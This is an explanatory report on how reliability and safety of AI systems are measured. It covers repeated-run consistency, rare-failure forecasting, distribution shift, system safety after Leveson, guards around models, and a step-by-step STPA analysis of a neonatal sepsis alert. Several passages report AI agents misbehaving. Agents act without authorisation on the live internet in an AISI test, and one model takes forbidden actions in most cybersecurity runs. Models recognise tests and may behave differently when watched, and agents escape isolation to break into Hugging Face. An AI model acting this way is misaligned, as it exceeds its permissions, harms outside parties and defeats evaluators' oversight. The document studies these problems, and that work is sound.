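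Real agents fall between A and B. In one *ORAgentBench* (2026) experiment, an agent made three attempts at each of 107 problems in operations research, the mathematics of planning and scheduling. About 27% of the attempts succeeded. The agent solved 47 problems at least once but only 14 all three times. With the same average, an agent like A would have solved the same 29 problems every time, and an agent like B would have solved about two problems all three times.

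Developers can report very different success rates for the same agent, depending on how they count repeated attempts. In *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), an agent running the model GLM-5.3-Flash solved 54% of 48 analytical tasks at least once in three attempts, and 31% all three times. The first figure is relevant if a person will pick the best of three attempts, and the second if the agent works alone. The two figures were equal for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on another group of tasks in the benchmark, where it succeeded in all three attempts on every task it solved at least once.

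Rabanser and colleagues looked for a trend. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026, running each task five times, and scored the consistency of the outcomes as

*C* = average over tasks of (2*p̂* − 1)²

where *p̂* is the share of a task's five runs that succeeded. A task scores 1 if all its runs succeed or all fail, 0.36 if four of the five succeed, and 0.04 if three do. Consistency stayed low for all the models, and small models were often as consistent as large ones or more so. The study also combined consistency with robustness to faults and rewording and with how well the agents' stated confidence matched their results. This overall reliability score rose only slightly over 24 months in which accuracy improved a lot.

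The result comes from only two benchmarks, and it is disappointing partly because of the formula for consistency. When an agent that always failed a task starts to solve it three times in five, its consistency on that task drops from 1 to 0.04, even though its users are better off. But the finding that agents often fail at tasks they can do does not depend on this formula. This finding matters more for an agent that issues refunds by itself than for one whose work a person reviews.

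Repeated runs also reveal bad behaviour that a single run would probably miss. UK AISI's *Incident Report* of August 2026 describes a cybersecurity test that the institute ran 122 times across several models. In 10 runs, an agent acted without authorisation on the live internet, targeting real people and organisations. Five runs picked at random would include none of those 10 about 65% of the time.

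### Small tests and millions of users

A failure rate that seems negligible in the laboratory can mean many failures in use. By the formula for failure-free testing, 30,000 trials without a failure rule out failure rates above about one in 10,000. If people use the product 10 million times a day, it could still fail 1,000 times a day. Testers would need about 30 million trials without a failure to rule out an average of more than one failure a day.

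Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, tried to predict rare failures from much smaller samples. Their method relies on the fact that a language model gives every possible answer some probability. A prompt that draws a refusal once may still have a one in 10,000 chance of drawing a harmful answer the next time. Testers can estimate that chance by sampling many answers to the same prompt. They can also calculate the chance of a particular answer directly from the model's internal probabilities. A test that records only whether the model refused does not capture these probabilities.

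In a large deployment, much of the danger comes from the few prompts with the highest chance of drawing a harmful answer. Let *Q*(*n*) be the level that only one prompt in *n* exceeds. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, suggests that for large *n*

−log *Q*(*n*) ≈ *C* × *n*⁻ᵏ

where *C* and *k* are constants that testers estimate from the ten most dangerous prompts in their sample.

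Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has one chance in a million (10⁻⁶) of producing a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). Going from 100 prompts to 1,000 shrinks the exponent by a third, and the formula predicts that each further tenfold increase will do the same. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then have a chance of about 10⁻²·⁷, and the worst in 100,000 about 10⁻¹·⁸, or one in 60. If testers had sampled one answer to each of 1,000 prompts, they would almost certainly have seen no harmful answers.

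Jones and colleagues checked the method on requests for instructions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances, with 100,000 machine-written prompts for each. When they used 900 prompts to predict the worst result among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual value. Across all the sample sizes they tried, the figure was 72%, and about a third of the forecasts underestimated the risk.

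Even an estimate accurate only to within a factor of ten can help a company judge whether to expect trouble in the first week or the first decade. The method needs far fewer trials because it assumes that the trend among the worst prompts continues beyond the sample. It also assumes that test prompts and real prompts come from the same distribution, and it works only for behaviour that the testers have thought of and can detect.

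Some researchers try to produce rare failures so that engineers can study them before release. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares methods of generating conversations that a model might plausibly have and that contain a chosen behaviour. No earlier training method beat a simple baseline, in which researchers sample from the model until the behaviour appears, keep those examples, and train a copy of the model on them. The baseline needs real examples, so it helps little with behaviours too rare to appear in sampling.

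### Inputs unlike the test set

The National Academies give three causes of *distribution shift*, a mismatch between a model's training data and the data it receives in use. The training data may omit some of the conditions in which the model will be used. The developers may have trained the model in a simulator, which never quite matches reality. Or the mix of cases may change, so that those rare in training become common. This last change often happens when a hospital with many veterans or rural patients adopts an imaging model trained on data from a university hospital's patients.

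An ordinary test set can hide a model's mistakes, because developers often make it by setting aside part of the data they collected for training. The National Academies describe a model that distinguished bears from dogs partly by the snow behind the bears. If all the photographs come from one collection, the bears in the test set stand in snow too, and the model gets a high score. The test set would have to include bears on grass to expose the mistake.

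Even a change in difficulty can make a score misleading. Carchidi describes a 2024 test in which Valmeekam and colleagues at Arizona State University gave OpenAI's o1-preview puzzles about stacking blocks. The model solved 97.8% of them, but only 23.6% of puzzles of the same kind that needed at least 20 steps. Fast Downward, a conventional planning program, solved every puzzle in both sets. Carchidi concludes that models like o1-preview are not reliable enough to run unsupervised where a failure could hurt someone. Most of his examples involve models from 2024 and 2025, which newer models have far surpassed, so they are better evidence about how to interpret a score than about what AI can do now.

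On public streets, a taxi will also meet objects that did not exist when the company collected its data. The car should slow down for them, but the vision model often fails to detect that they are new. According to the National Academies, this happens because a network learns only the features that its training task required. If it learned to separate cars from cyclists by their outline, it may have no internal representation of what makes a new kind of vehicle different, and will then confidently classify it as one or the other. Engineers cannot rule out such errors with proofs, because existing methods do not scale to large networks, so they have to rely on testing.

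Unusual conditions can also affect many copies of a model at once. Carchidi writes that during a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, a number of Waymo's cars stopped in the street with their hazard lights on because the traffic signals were dark. Remote staff had to deal with many stopped cars at the same time, which appears to have overwhelmed them. A test set can include a dark traffic signal, but testing the model on it would not show what happens when a whole district goes dark.

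### Models that recognise a test

Language models raise a further difficulty because they can often tell a test from real use. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, asked 12 models to distinguish 413 test transcripts from 333 transcripts of real use. Depending on the model, the chance of rating a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one was between 0.76 and 0.89, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The newest model scored highest in each of the Anthropic, OpenAI and Google families.

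Models show this ability when someone asks them whether they are being tested. That does not establish that they consider the question unprompted, or that they behave differently when they think they are in a test. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) points out that safety benchmarks depend on the assumption that models do not behave differently, because developers treat behaviour in a test as a reliable guide to behaviour in use.

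Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) met this problem when comparing models in the UK AISI report *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and recorded how often each model went beyond the limits of its task. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the most serious kind of forbidden action in 60% of runs. Two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5.1 and Opus 5.5, did so in less than 1%.

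Järviniemi and colleagues could not confidently credit this large drop to better *alignment*, meaning closer agreement between a model's behaviour and its developers' intentions. The newer models may have behaved well because they recognised the test. Mythos 5 suggested in only 2% of runs that its conduct might be under test, while the newer models did so much more often.

Recognising a test can also make a model look worse than it is, because a model that believes it is in a simulation may do things it would not do to real people. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of runs that the results from its software tools were fabricated, which makes its score hard to interpret. Järviniemi and colleagues still advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour in such a test as important evidence of a problem, partly because some models also state that they are in a simulation during real use. The evidence about whether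 models recognise tests comes mostly from their written reasoning and their answers to questions, and a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

The effect on the statistics could be severe. Suppose a model never fails when it recognises a test, and otherwise fails as often as it does in real use. If it recognises a share *r* of *n* clean trials, only the other (1 − *r*)*n* trials carry any information, and the bound on its failure rate becomes about

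3 / ((1 − *r*)*n*)

If the model recognises 90% of trials as tests (*r* = 90%), 30,000 trials without a failure let testers rule out failure rates above one in 1,000, instead of one in 10,000. If it recognises every trial, they can't rule out any failure rate, and more trials of the same kind would not help. Testers seldom know the value of *r*.

When the taxi company's tests leave out snow, the share of driving in snow limits the error. There is no such limit when a model behaves differently in tests, since none of its real use is a test. Evaluators can make their tests more realistic, but newer models are also getting better at distinguishing tests from real use. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) mentions an outside evaluator who declined to issue an assessment of one advanced model because it frequently remarked that it was being tested, which made the results seem unreliable.

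### Comparing versions and finding strange errors

Laboratory tests are most trustworthy when engineers compare two versions of a model. Both can run on the same cases, with the same prompts and hardware, so an unrepresentative test set or a few errors in the answer key affect both versions. The comparison may still mislead if one version more often recognises that it is being tested, but this is hardly a concern for a vision model.

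Suppose the taxi company's old model misses 50 pedestrians in 1,000 images and its new one misses 40. The totals alone don't show whether the new model is better. If the new model detects 15 people the old one missed and misses 5 the old one detected, chance would produce a split at least that uneven only about 4% of the time. If those numbers are 45 and 35, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time. This calculation is called McNemar's test. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) applies it to tasks that an agent solves on every run, to test whether a change of settings has made the agent more or less dependable.

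Engineers should check which detections were lost even when the total improves. The new model misses 35 people whom the old one detected, and these people may have something in common, such as dark clothing. Because the test is repeatable, engineers can keep those 35 images and run every later version on them.

Tests also uncover errors nobody would think to look for. Carchidi describes how Vendrow and colleagues removed faulty questions from older benchmarks that the field considered solved, so that a perfect score was possible. Most of the models they tested in early 2025 still made simple mistakes, some of them in odd patterns. Three models chose the first event on more than 85% of questions that asked which of two events happened second, sometimes after working out the correct order in their reasoning. When a problem called for rounding up, Claude 3.5 Sonnet mistakenly raised whole numbers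 about 20% of the time, especially if they were close to a prime.

An engineer asked how an assistant that does calculations could fail might list wrong units, misplaced decimal points and misread questions, but would probably not think of errors involving prime numbers.

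## Why a reliable component can be part of an unsafe system

Even if the taxi company overcomes all these difficulties and establishes that its vision model misses only one pedestrian in ten million, the taxi service could still be dangerous. Leveson writes in *Engineering a Safer World* that "high reliability is neither necessary nor sufficient for safety." Strong evidence supports the claim that it is not sufficient, but whether it is necessary depends on what else is in the system.

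### Reliable parts in an unsafe system

Investigators attributed the loss of NASA's Mars Polar Lander to spurious signals from its landing legs. The legs produced these signals, as expected, when they unfolded during the descent. Engineers had told the software developers that such signals would mean the craft had landed, so the program shut down the engines while the craft was still in the air. The legs and the program both met their specifications, so testing either one for longer against its specification would have found nothing wrong. Leveson calls this a component interaction accident, as opposed to an accident in which a part breaks.

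Such accidents are common in aviation. Drawing on long experience of assessing critical computer systems, Bloomfield and Rushby (2024) report in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that no modern aircraft accident has resulted from a failure to check that a system met its safety requirements; the mistakes were in the requirements. For example, the designers of the Boeing 737 MAX had not dealt with the danger from a fault in a single sensor before the aircraft's two fatal crashes.

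This is good evidence that meeting a specification does not make an aircraft safe, but it comes from an industry that spends heavily on reviewing and testing its software, and nobody can check a learned model as thoroughly. In their longer report, *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective* (2024), Bloomfield and Rushby accept that many disasters arise from interactions between working parts, but they concentrate on component failures because current AI components fail so often. Improving the vision model is still worthwhile, though it can't make the taxi service safe by itself.

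Leveson also gives the example of a tank of flammable gas. Thicker walls make the tank more reliable because it bursts less often, but when it does burst, the pressure is higher and the explosion does more damage. If the explosion kills five times as many people, expected deaths fall by half when a burst becomes a tenth as likely, but rise by two thirds when it becomes only a third as likely. A failure rate doesn't measure severity, so it can't show on its own whether people are safer. Similarly, an update to the vision model that halves the number of missed pedestrians could make the taxi more dangerous if the remaining misses happen at higher speeds.

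Even a whole system can be reliable and unsafe. A chemical plant can meet its production target every day while leaking toxins into a river. Safety also depends on the setting. Leveson's *Safety-III* compares firing a gun in an empty desert with firing it in a crowded mall. The gun is equally reliable in both places, but it is far more likely to hurt someone in the mall.

### Unreliable parts in a safe system

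The textbook chapter *Safety* returns to the gas tank to show how engineers can manage with a less reliable part. If they add a valve that releases gas before the pressure gets dangerously high, the tank can have thinner walls. Similarly, railway engineers design trains to stop if their equipment fails, so that a failure causes a delay rather than an injury. The taxi company could limit its cars to walking pace in a crowded car park, so that they would seldom injure anyone even if the vision model often missed people.

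People can also prevent accidents by being unreliable. An operator who ignores the written procedure is unreliable by definition, but Leveson notes that operators have often averted accidents by doing so when the procedure was wrong for the situation. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, one of the operators' major mistakes was following the procedures the utility had given them.

Leveson's claim that reliability is "not necessary" for safety is true of many individual components but not of every system. The gas tank still needs a reliable valve, because its thin walls burst if the valve sticks. Relying on the valve instead of the walls helps because a valve is easier to test and replace. A fail-safe design also needs a safe state to fall back on. A train can stop safely almost anywhere, but an airliner that loses all its engines over the ocean cannot, so its engines have to be reliable.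 A taxi can usually stop safely, though not on a level crossing.

### Organised complexity

Leveson uses systems theory to explain why testing components does not establish that a system is safe. Researchers developed the theory from the 1930s onwards to study things that they could not understand one part at a time. It distinguishes systems by how their parts interact.

A bridge has *organised simplicity*. Engineers can study each beam separately, work out how it affects its neighbours, and combine the results, because a beam behaves the same way in the bridge as on a test bench. A gas has *unorganised complexity*. It contains too many molecules to follow individually, but they move so irregularly that averages predict its pressure very well.

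A taxi service has *organised complexity*, like most large systems that combine software and people. Its parts affect each other too much for engineers to study them one by one. For example, how carefully the remote staff respond to a call depends on how many other cars are calling, which depends on which situations the vision model handles poorly that day. The parts also behave in too orderly a way for engineers to treat them as random. A situation that stops one car is likely to stop many, as in the San Francisco power cut, so engineers can learn little from an average of 20 calls an hour about whether the staff could handle 300 in ten minutes.

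Engineers therefore can't calculate the safety of the taxi service by multiplying the reliabilities of its parts, the method Lusser used for missiles, because the parts affect each other and accidents can happen even when no part fails.

Statistics can still be useful for complex systems. A crash rate per million miles includes the effects of interactions between the cars, staff and other drivers, because those interactions took place while the cars covered those miles. The person counting the crashes doesn't need to understand what caused them. Leveson herself has endorsed this kind of measure. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) write that the proper way to compare organisations' safety is to calculate accident rates for a given activity over a common period.

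Organised complexity limits what a crash rate can predict. The rate describes the service as it was when the data were collected, and a cut in remote staff could change the rate even if the cars stayed the same. The cars are also not independent trials, because a single faulty update reaches all of them.

In *Safety-III*, Leveson is more sceptical about good records. She writes that when losses do not occur, people think the risk has fallen, although only their perception has changed, and that the resulting overconfidence may increase the risk. She is right that a clean record does not itself make a system safer, but it can, like failure-free testing, justify a lower estimate of the risk under the conditions the cars have met. Her warning is most useful for conditions the cars have not yet encountered.

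### From failure rates to constraints

*System Safety and Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, 2022) applies Leveson's lessons to AI. Dobbe recommends that developers look for hazards in the whole system instead of concentrating on the model's reliability. He also recommends relying less on estimates of how likely harm is and more on setting and enforcing *constraints*, which are requirements on what the system must or must not do.

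His reason is that developers train an AI model to improve a single score, such as the share of correct answers. That score combines dangerous mistakes with harmless ones, so training can make a dangerous output rarer but cannot rule it out. The developers may never have listed which situations are dangerous. A constraint has to be explicit, like the rule that the taxi must slow down when its sensors disagree. A separate speed limiter could enforce that rule.

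A controller, whether a person or a machine, must meet four conditions to enforce a constraint. It must have objectives and constraints to uphold (the *goal* condition), be able to affect the system (*action*), be able to find out what state the system is in (*observability*), and have an adequate picture of how the system works (*model*). For a person who supervises an AI, that picture must include how the AI behaves.

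The ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized after leaving Zeebrugge with its bow doors open, and 193 people died. *Engineering a Safer World* describes how its captain came to believe the doors were shut. He met the goal condition because he had to keep the doors closed at sea, and the action condition because he could have stayed in port. But he didn't meet the observability condition, because he couldn't see the doors from the wheelhouse, which had no indicator light for them.

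Dobbe applies the conditions to the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities used a risk classification system and wrongly accused more than 26,000 families of fraud. Many fell deep into debt or had to give up their homes. Dobbe finds that the system influenced decisions about families (action) but used illegitimate inputs (observability). It did not account for how a false accusation affects a family (model) and had no safeguards against false accusations (goal). He argues that if the designers had considered families' finances and health, they could have required a proper way to contest an accusation before it did lasting damage.

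A more accurate classifier would have made far fewer false accusations, but it would not have reduced the harm from each one. Suppose 1% of 100,000 families commit fraud, and a classifier correctly classifies 95% of guilty families and 95% of innocent ones. It flags 950 guilty families and 4,950 innocent ones. At 99% accuracy, it flags 990 of each. Each of those 990 innocent families still faces the same debts and has no better chance of clearing its name.

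Dobbe thinks that an analysis that included the human side would naturally have identified these hazards. That is easier to believe in hindsight, because analysts look for ways to prevent the losses that stakeholders have listed, and a government determined to catch fraudsters might not have listed the ruin of an innocent family. Statistics are also still needed once a constraint is in place. For example, a right of appeal protects people only if they manage to use it, so somebody has to measure how often they do.

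### What to count as a failure

The disagreement is partly about what "failure" means. Leveson judges failure against a component's requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby use a broader definition from dependable computing, under which a system also fails if it doesn't behave as people implicitly expected. Everyone expected the Mars lander to keep its engines on until it landed, so by this definition the lander failed even though its legs and software did not.

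Testers could go further and count any behaviour of the whole system that leads to a hazard as a failure. A failure rate would then measure safety, or at least a large part of it. If hazard *i* occurs with frequency *f*ᵢ, leads to a loss with probability *q*ᵢ, and does harm of severity *s*ᵢ when it does, then

expected harm = Σ *f*ᵢ × *q*ᵢ × *s*ᵢ

Hazards are easier to test for than losses because they are more common. Suppose a taxi gets too close to someone to stop in time on one trip in 1,000, and the person steps out on one in 10,000 of those occasions. The loss rate is then one in ten million trips. Testers would need about 30 million trips without a loss to support a claim that losses are that rare, but only about 3,000 trips without the hazard to support a claim that it occurs on no more than one trip in 1,000. They would still need evidence about how often people step out when the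 taxi is too close to stop.

So Leveson and the statisticians disagree partly about what to count. But even with the broader definition, testers have to know which states are hazardous before they can count them, and they have to run the whole system. A full rehearsal of the lander's descent with the real legs and software might have exposed the problem by accident. Tests of the software alone would not have, because its specification contained the mistake.

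Engineers also need probabilities to decide which hazards to deal with first. *Safety* describes the usual practice of ranking hazards by likelihood multiplied by severity. Rough categories such as "unlikely" and "severe" are often enough for this ranking.

Leveson objects that analysts tend to omit whatever they cannot quantify. She describes an Air Force system with a relief valve and a backup that an operator was supposed to open if the main valve stuck. An extensive risk assessment had correctly found that both valves were unlikely to fail together. When the main valve stayed shut, its indicator lights still came on because they were wired to show only that power had reached the valve. The operator saw no reason to open the backup, and the system exploded. No one had put a probability on the wiring mistake, and Leveson points out that anyone who had known about it should have fixed it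 instead.

Her answer works for a wiring mistake but not for hazards inherent in the task. The taxi, for example, has to drive near people. A lower speed limit would prevent some injuries but make journeys longer, and some passengers might go back to driving themselves. The company can't choose a limit sensibly without estimating these effects. Constraints can also conflict. Leveson's example is a train whose doors must stay shut unless it has stopped at a platform, but must open anywhere in an emergency. Dulac and colleagues accept that designers have to make such trade-offs, and that engineers can inform a decision about acceptable risk but cannot settle it.

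Aircraft designers use both approaches. Bloomfield and Rushby describe requirements that a certain failure should be so rare that it is not expected even once in the combined lifetimes of all aircraft of that type. They also describe the rule that no single fault may cause a catastrophe, which engineers can apply without estimating how likely any fault is.

### Guards around the model

Testing alone cannot provide very high assurance, and nobody understands a learned model well enough to provide the remaining assurance. In *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, Bloomfield and Rushby therefore recommend that engineers design systems to depend as little as possible on the AI. They contrast this with what they call the trustworthiness perspective, in which developers try to make the model itself dependable through careful training and internal safeguards.

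Engineers' main tool for making such a system safer is a *guard*, a simpler component that checks what the AI does while the system is running and steps in if necessary. A guard can work without a complete model of the system, just as protection equipment in a nuclear plant keeps pressure and temperature within limits without a detailed model of the reactor core. Engineers can layer several guards so that one catches what another misses. In 2024, Bloomfield and Rushby examined company and government plans for AI safety and found no such architecture. The plans relied on adjusting the AI model, an approach Bloomfield and Rushby compare to having a fox guard a henhouse.

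Guards also make statistical testing more useful. Engineers can specify a speed limiter exactly and test it to a modest target, which they cannot do for the vision model. But a guard that prevents collisions has to locate other road users, and it may need another AI model to do so. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge this difficulty and suggest using components that work in different ways, adding further layers, and restricting the AI to small, tightly defined sets of conditions.

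Dulac and colleagues list guards such as redundancy and protection systems among the least effective and most expensive ways to make a design safe, and they point out that an added safety device can itself cause an accident. In 1966 a piece of zirconium, installed as an extra safety feature in the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, broke off and blocked the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted. They prefer to remove the hazard. For instance, if the taxis stopped only in off-street bays, no passenger could open a door into a cyclist's path, and preventing that accident wouldn't depend on a detector. It makes sense to try this first, but the company can't remove pedestrians from the streets, so it will need guards as well.

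### When the system has no clear edge

All these methods assume that engineers can define the system. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, doubts that they can do this for highly capable AI. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe, and it starts with a boundary around the system, a set of operating conditions and a definition of harm. Long argues that engineers who try to apply these methods to advanced AI immediately run into unsolved scientific problems in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents are and how they pursue goals.

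Where engineers draw the system's boundary affects what they try to fix after a failure. During a cybersecurity evaluation at OpenAI in 2026, AI agents escaped their isolation and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Autio (2026), in *Agent-Boundary Uncertainty*, asks whether the agent was the model's weights, one running copy, a copy with its tools and memory, or the whole group of copies that had been exchanging messages. Singh (2026), in *Detecting AI Agent Failures Is Not Enough to Govern Them*, would also include the company, arguing that talk of agents "going rogue" obscures OpenAI's responsibility for the conditions that made the breach possible.

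Operating conditions are hard to state when a developer sells a general-purpose model. As Bloomfield and Rushby note, the developer usually doesn't know where customers will use it or what safeguards they will put around it, so the customers have to do most of the hazard analysis. Harm is also becoming harder to define. Fearnley and Habli argue in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* that "safety" in AI has expanded to cover milder harms and new kinds of harm.

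These problems are at least as serious for statistical testing. In the OpenAI evaluation, supposedly independent runs shared their discoveries through a makeshift message board, so 1,000 such runs might count as only one trial. Testers also need to know how often each operating condition occurs, while hazard analysts can work from a list of conditions that might occur. Testers must also decide whether each output counts as a failure, which requires a more exact definition of harm than a list of losses.

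The objection does not apply to all testing, because evaluators can notice alarming behaviour that nobody had defined in advance. One such discovery may be enough to stop a release, but evaluators can't derive a meaningful failure rate from it.

Others at York are more hopeful. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that the established methods can help with the most advanced AI systems too. Long's objection is also much weaker when the AI has a narrow job. For example, a hospital model that reads patient records and produces a risk score has a known set of users and a fairly clear list of possible harms. An agent with internet access may not stay within the boundary drawn on a diagram, so engineers have to enforce that boundary with permissions, network isolation and people who watch for breaches, and then analyse how each of those could fail.

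## STPA step by step on a hospital warning system

A hospital in the Netherlands is developing a model for a narrow task, estimating the risk that a very preterm infant is developing sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. The model should alert doctors before they suspect sepsis themselves. *From Silos to Systems* uses it as the first of three case studies of STPA. The example is convenient because one can evaluate the model alone, analyse the ward around it, and compare the recommendations.

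The model screens for late-onset sepsis, which begins after the first week of life and comes from bacteria in the infant's surroundings. The early signs resemble those of other conditions, and the standard test, a blood culture, often turns positive only when the disease is well advanced. Doctors therefore tend to prescribe antibiotics as soon as they suspect sepsis, although these have side effects. The Netherlands AI Coalition (NL AIC) describes an earlier sepsis project at University Medical Center Utrecht. In 60% of cases there, doctors had given antibiotics as a precaution and the blood tests then came back negative.

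Van den Berg, Medina and colleagues (2023), in *Development and clinical impact assessment of a machine-learning model for early prediction*, explain how they built the model. Its raw material is each infant's heart rate and oxygen saturation, which the ward's monitors record every minute. A program turns these into features *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, such as how much the heart rate has varied, and combines them by logistic regression:

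risk = 1 / (1 + e^−(*b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + … + *b*ₙ*x*ₙ))

Training sets the weights *b*. If the risk rises above a threshold, the software raises an alarm. Doctors can see which features contributed to the alarm, so this model is much less opaque than the taxi's vision model. But like that model, it has no full specification, so the developers have to judge it by its results.

### Evaluating the model alone

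As an invented example, suppose the developers test a model on 1,000 infants, of whom 100 have sepsis. The model's *sensitivity*, the share of infants with sepsis that it flags, is 90%. Its *specificity*, the share of infants without sepsis that it does not flag, is also 90%. It flags 90 of the 100 infants with sepsis and 90 of the 900 without it, so half the alarms are false. Of the 820 infants without an alarm, 10 (about 1.2%) have sepsis.

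The real model is weaker than the invented one. Van den Berg and colleagues used records of 292 infants with sepsis and 1,497 without. At the moment doctors first suspected sepsis, the model had an AUC of 0.73, meaning that it gave a random infant with sepsis a higher risk than a random infant without it 73% of the time. The invented model would have an AUC of about 0.9 or more. The developers also simulated hourly predictions over each infant's whole stay. The real model detected at least 47% of cases before doctors suspected them, with no more than three alarms a day, the limit the developers had set to avoid *alarm fatigue*, in which staff stop responding to alarms because there are too many.

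If the specificity of 90% applied to each hourly prediction instead of each infant, an infant without sepsis would set off 2.4 false alarms a day on average, and a ward with 20 such infants would have 48.

A model can also score well by using signs of what doctors already suspect. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a study of a sepsis model that the company Epic supplies to American hospitals. The researchers suspect that some of the model's inputs reflect doctors' existing suspicions. For example, a model could learn that patients whose doctors have ordered a certain test often have sepsis. It would score well on old records but add little on the ward, where the doctor who ordered the test is already worried. Van den Berg and colleagues took care to leave out such inputs.

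The developers could respond to the invented test result in several ways. They could lower the alarm threshold, which might catch 95 infants instead of 90 but raise false alarms from 90 to 180. They could collect more records of infants with sepsis, since a sensitivity based on 100 infants has a margin of error of about six percentage points either way. They could also retrain the model with added signals such as breathing and movement, and test it at another hospital. *Validation of three late-onset sepsis prediction models*, a study of similar models, notes that independent validation is scarce. Its own test included only 12 infants with sepsis, so one more missed case would lower a model's sensitivity by about eight percentage points.

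All these recommendations are for the developers and concern the model or what people know about it. They do not cover what happens on the ward after an alarm or when there is none. At the time of the case study, the Dutch model was running in *shadow mode*, in which it makes predictions that doctors do not use. This safely measures accuracy on new patients, but it cannot show whether an alarm would mislead doctors.

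### Step 1: losses and hazards

Leveson and Thomas divide STPA into four steps. Analysts define the purpose of the analysis, draw the control structure, identify unsafe control actions, and work out what could cause them. This section applies the steps to an invented hospital that uses the sepsis alert every day. The hospital's rules are also invented, but the losses and the core of the control structure come from the case study.

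The case study lists five losses:

- L1: death or injury of an infant
- L2: loss of staff time
- L3: loss of reputation for the doctors or the hospital
- L4: loss of patient privacy
- L5: loss of quality in the care or the technology

It also names three hazards in clinical use. The doctor may misunderstand the model's output, may wrongly diagnose sepsis and prescribe antibiotics, or may diagnose sepsis too late. By the rules in Leveson and Thomas's handbook, these are closer to causes than to hazards, because each names one part of the system. If the hazard is a late diagnosis by the doctor, analysts may overlook an infant whose doctor made the diagnosis promptly but whose antibiotics arrived three hours late. Two hazards that follow the rules would be:

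- H1: An infant with sepsis goes without effective treatment for longer than the agreed limit. [L1]
- H2: An infant without an infection receives antibiotics. [L1, L2]

The brackets link each hazard to the losses it can cause. Doctors cannot avoid H2 completely, because they often have to start treatment before a test can rule out infection. H2 still counts as a hazard, since they would prevent it if they could.

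The analysts then invert each hazard to get a safety constraint. An infant with sepsis must receive effective treatment within the agreed time limit. An infant without an infection must not receive antibiotics, and if one does, staff must detect the error and stop the antibiotics. Leveson and Thomas advise against naming a solution at this stage. Neither constraint mentions the model, so the analysts can still conclude that a faster blood test would help more than a better alert.

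### Step 2: the control structure

A *control structure* is a diagram of who or what controls what. Those with more authority are higher up, commands go down, and *feedback*, the information a controller receives about what it controls, goes up. The case study's diagram for clinical use contains the doctor, laboratory, infant and warning system, and leaves out nurses and parents for simplicity. The version below adds the invented hospital's managers and the developers.

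| Controller | Controls | Commands | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital management | The ward and its use of the alert | Rules for responding to alerts, staffing, approval of new software | Incident reports, costs |
| Developers | The alert software | Alarm threshold, new versions | A log of alarms, but no regular news from the ward |
| Doctor | The infant's tests and treatment | Orders for blood tests and antibiotics | Examinations, nurses' observations, monitors, test results and, if use is optional, alerts |
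| Alert software | The doctor, if a rule makes alerts binding | High-risk alert | The infant's heart rate and oxygen saturation |

The table lists commands that a controller can give. Leveson and Thomas deliberately do not assume that anyone will obey them, because the later steps examine what happens when a command is not carried out as intended.

The alert's place in the diagram depends on hospital policy. If doctors may ignore it, it is feedback, like a thermometer reading. If they must act on it, the software is in effect giving them orders and belongs above them in the diagram. *From Silos to Systems* therefore draws two diagrams. Management could move the hospital from one to the other by changing a rule, without changing any measurement of the model's accuracy.

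Each controller also has a *process model*, which is its representation of the state of the thing it controls. A person's process model is their understanding of the situation. Analysts work out what feedback a controller needs by asking what information its responsibilities require. In this example, they find two gaps without running the model. The doctor has to decide which infants to examine first. If there is no alert for an infant, the doctor needs to know whether the software has calculated a low risk or has stopped receiving data, and nothing in the table provides that information. The developers have to set the threshold, so they need to know which alarms were correct, but the blood test results go to the doctor and nobody sends them on to the developers.

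### Step 3: unsafe control actions

An *unsafe control action* is a command that leads to a hazard in a particular context, assuming worst-case conditions. A command can be unsafe in four ways: the controller does not give it when someone needs it, gives it when it does harm, gives it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or continues it for too long or stops it too soon. The last type applies only to commands that have a duration, such as a course of antibiotics. Leveson and Thomas say that these four types are provably complete.

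Each unsafe control action has five parts: the source, the type, the command, the context and the link to a hazard. The first three examples below are based on the case study, which found 12 unsafe control actions in clinical use. The last two are invented.

| | Source | Type | Command | Context | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCA-1 | Alert software | does not give | a high-risk alert | while an infant is developing sepsis | H1 |
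| UCA-2 | Doctor | gives | antibiotics | when the infant has no infection | H2 |
| UCA-3 | Doctor | gives too late | an order for a blood test | more than *X* hours after an infant first shows signs of sepsis | H1 |
| UCA-4 | Doctor | continues too long | antibiotics | after tests have ruled out infection | H2 |
| UCA-5 | Developers | do not give | a new alarm threshold | after a change in care has altered the infants' heart rates | H1, H2 |

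Analysts can leave a value such as *X* open until doctors have agreed on it.

The context has to describe the actual situation. Writing "The doctor gives antibiotics when the doctor wrongly believes the infant is infected" would be a mistake, because the false belief is only one possible cause of UCA-2. A doctor who knows that the infant is probably healthy might also give antibiotics because a rule requires it.

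Leveson and Thomas do not allow an analyst to delete UCA-1 on the grounds that an experienced nurse would notice a sick infant without any alert. STPA is a worst-case method, and on some nights the experienced nurse will be busy with another infant.

UCA-1 includes the 10 infants the invented model missed, so testing the model gives some idea of how often UCA-1 would happen. The other four UCAs concern commands from doctors and developers, which such a test does not measure.

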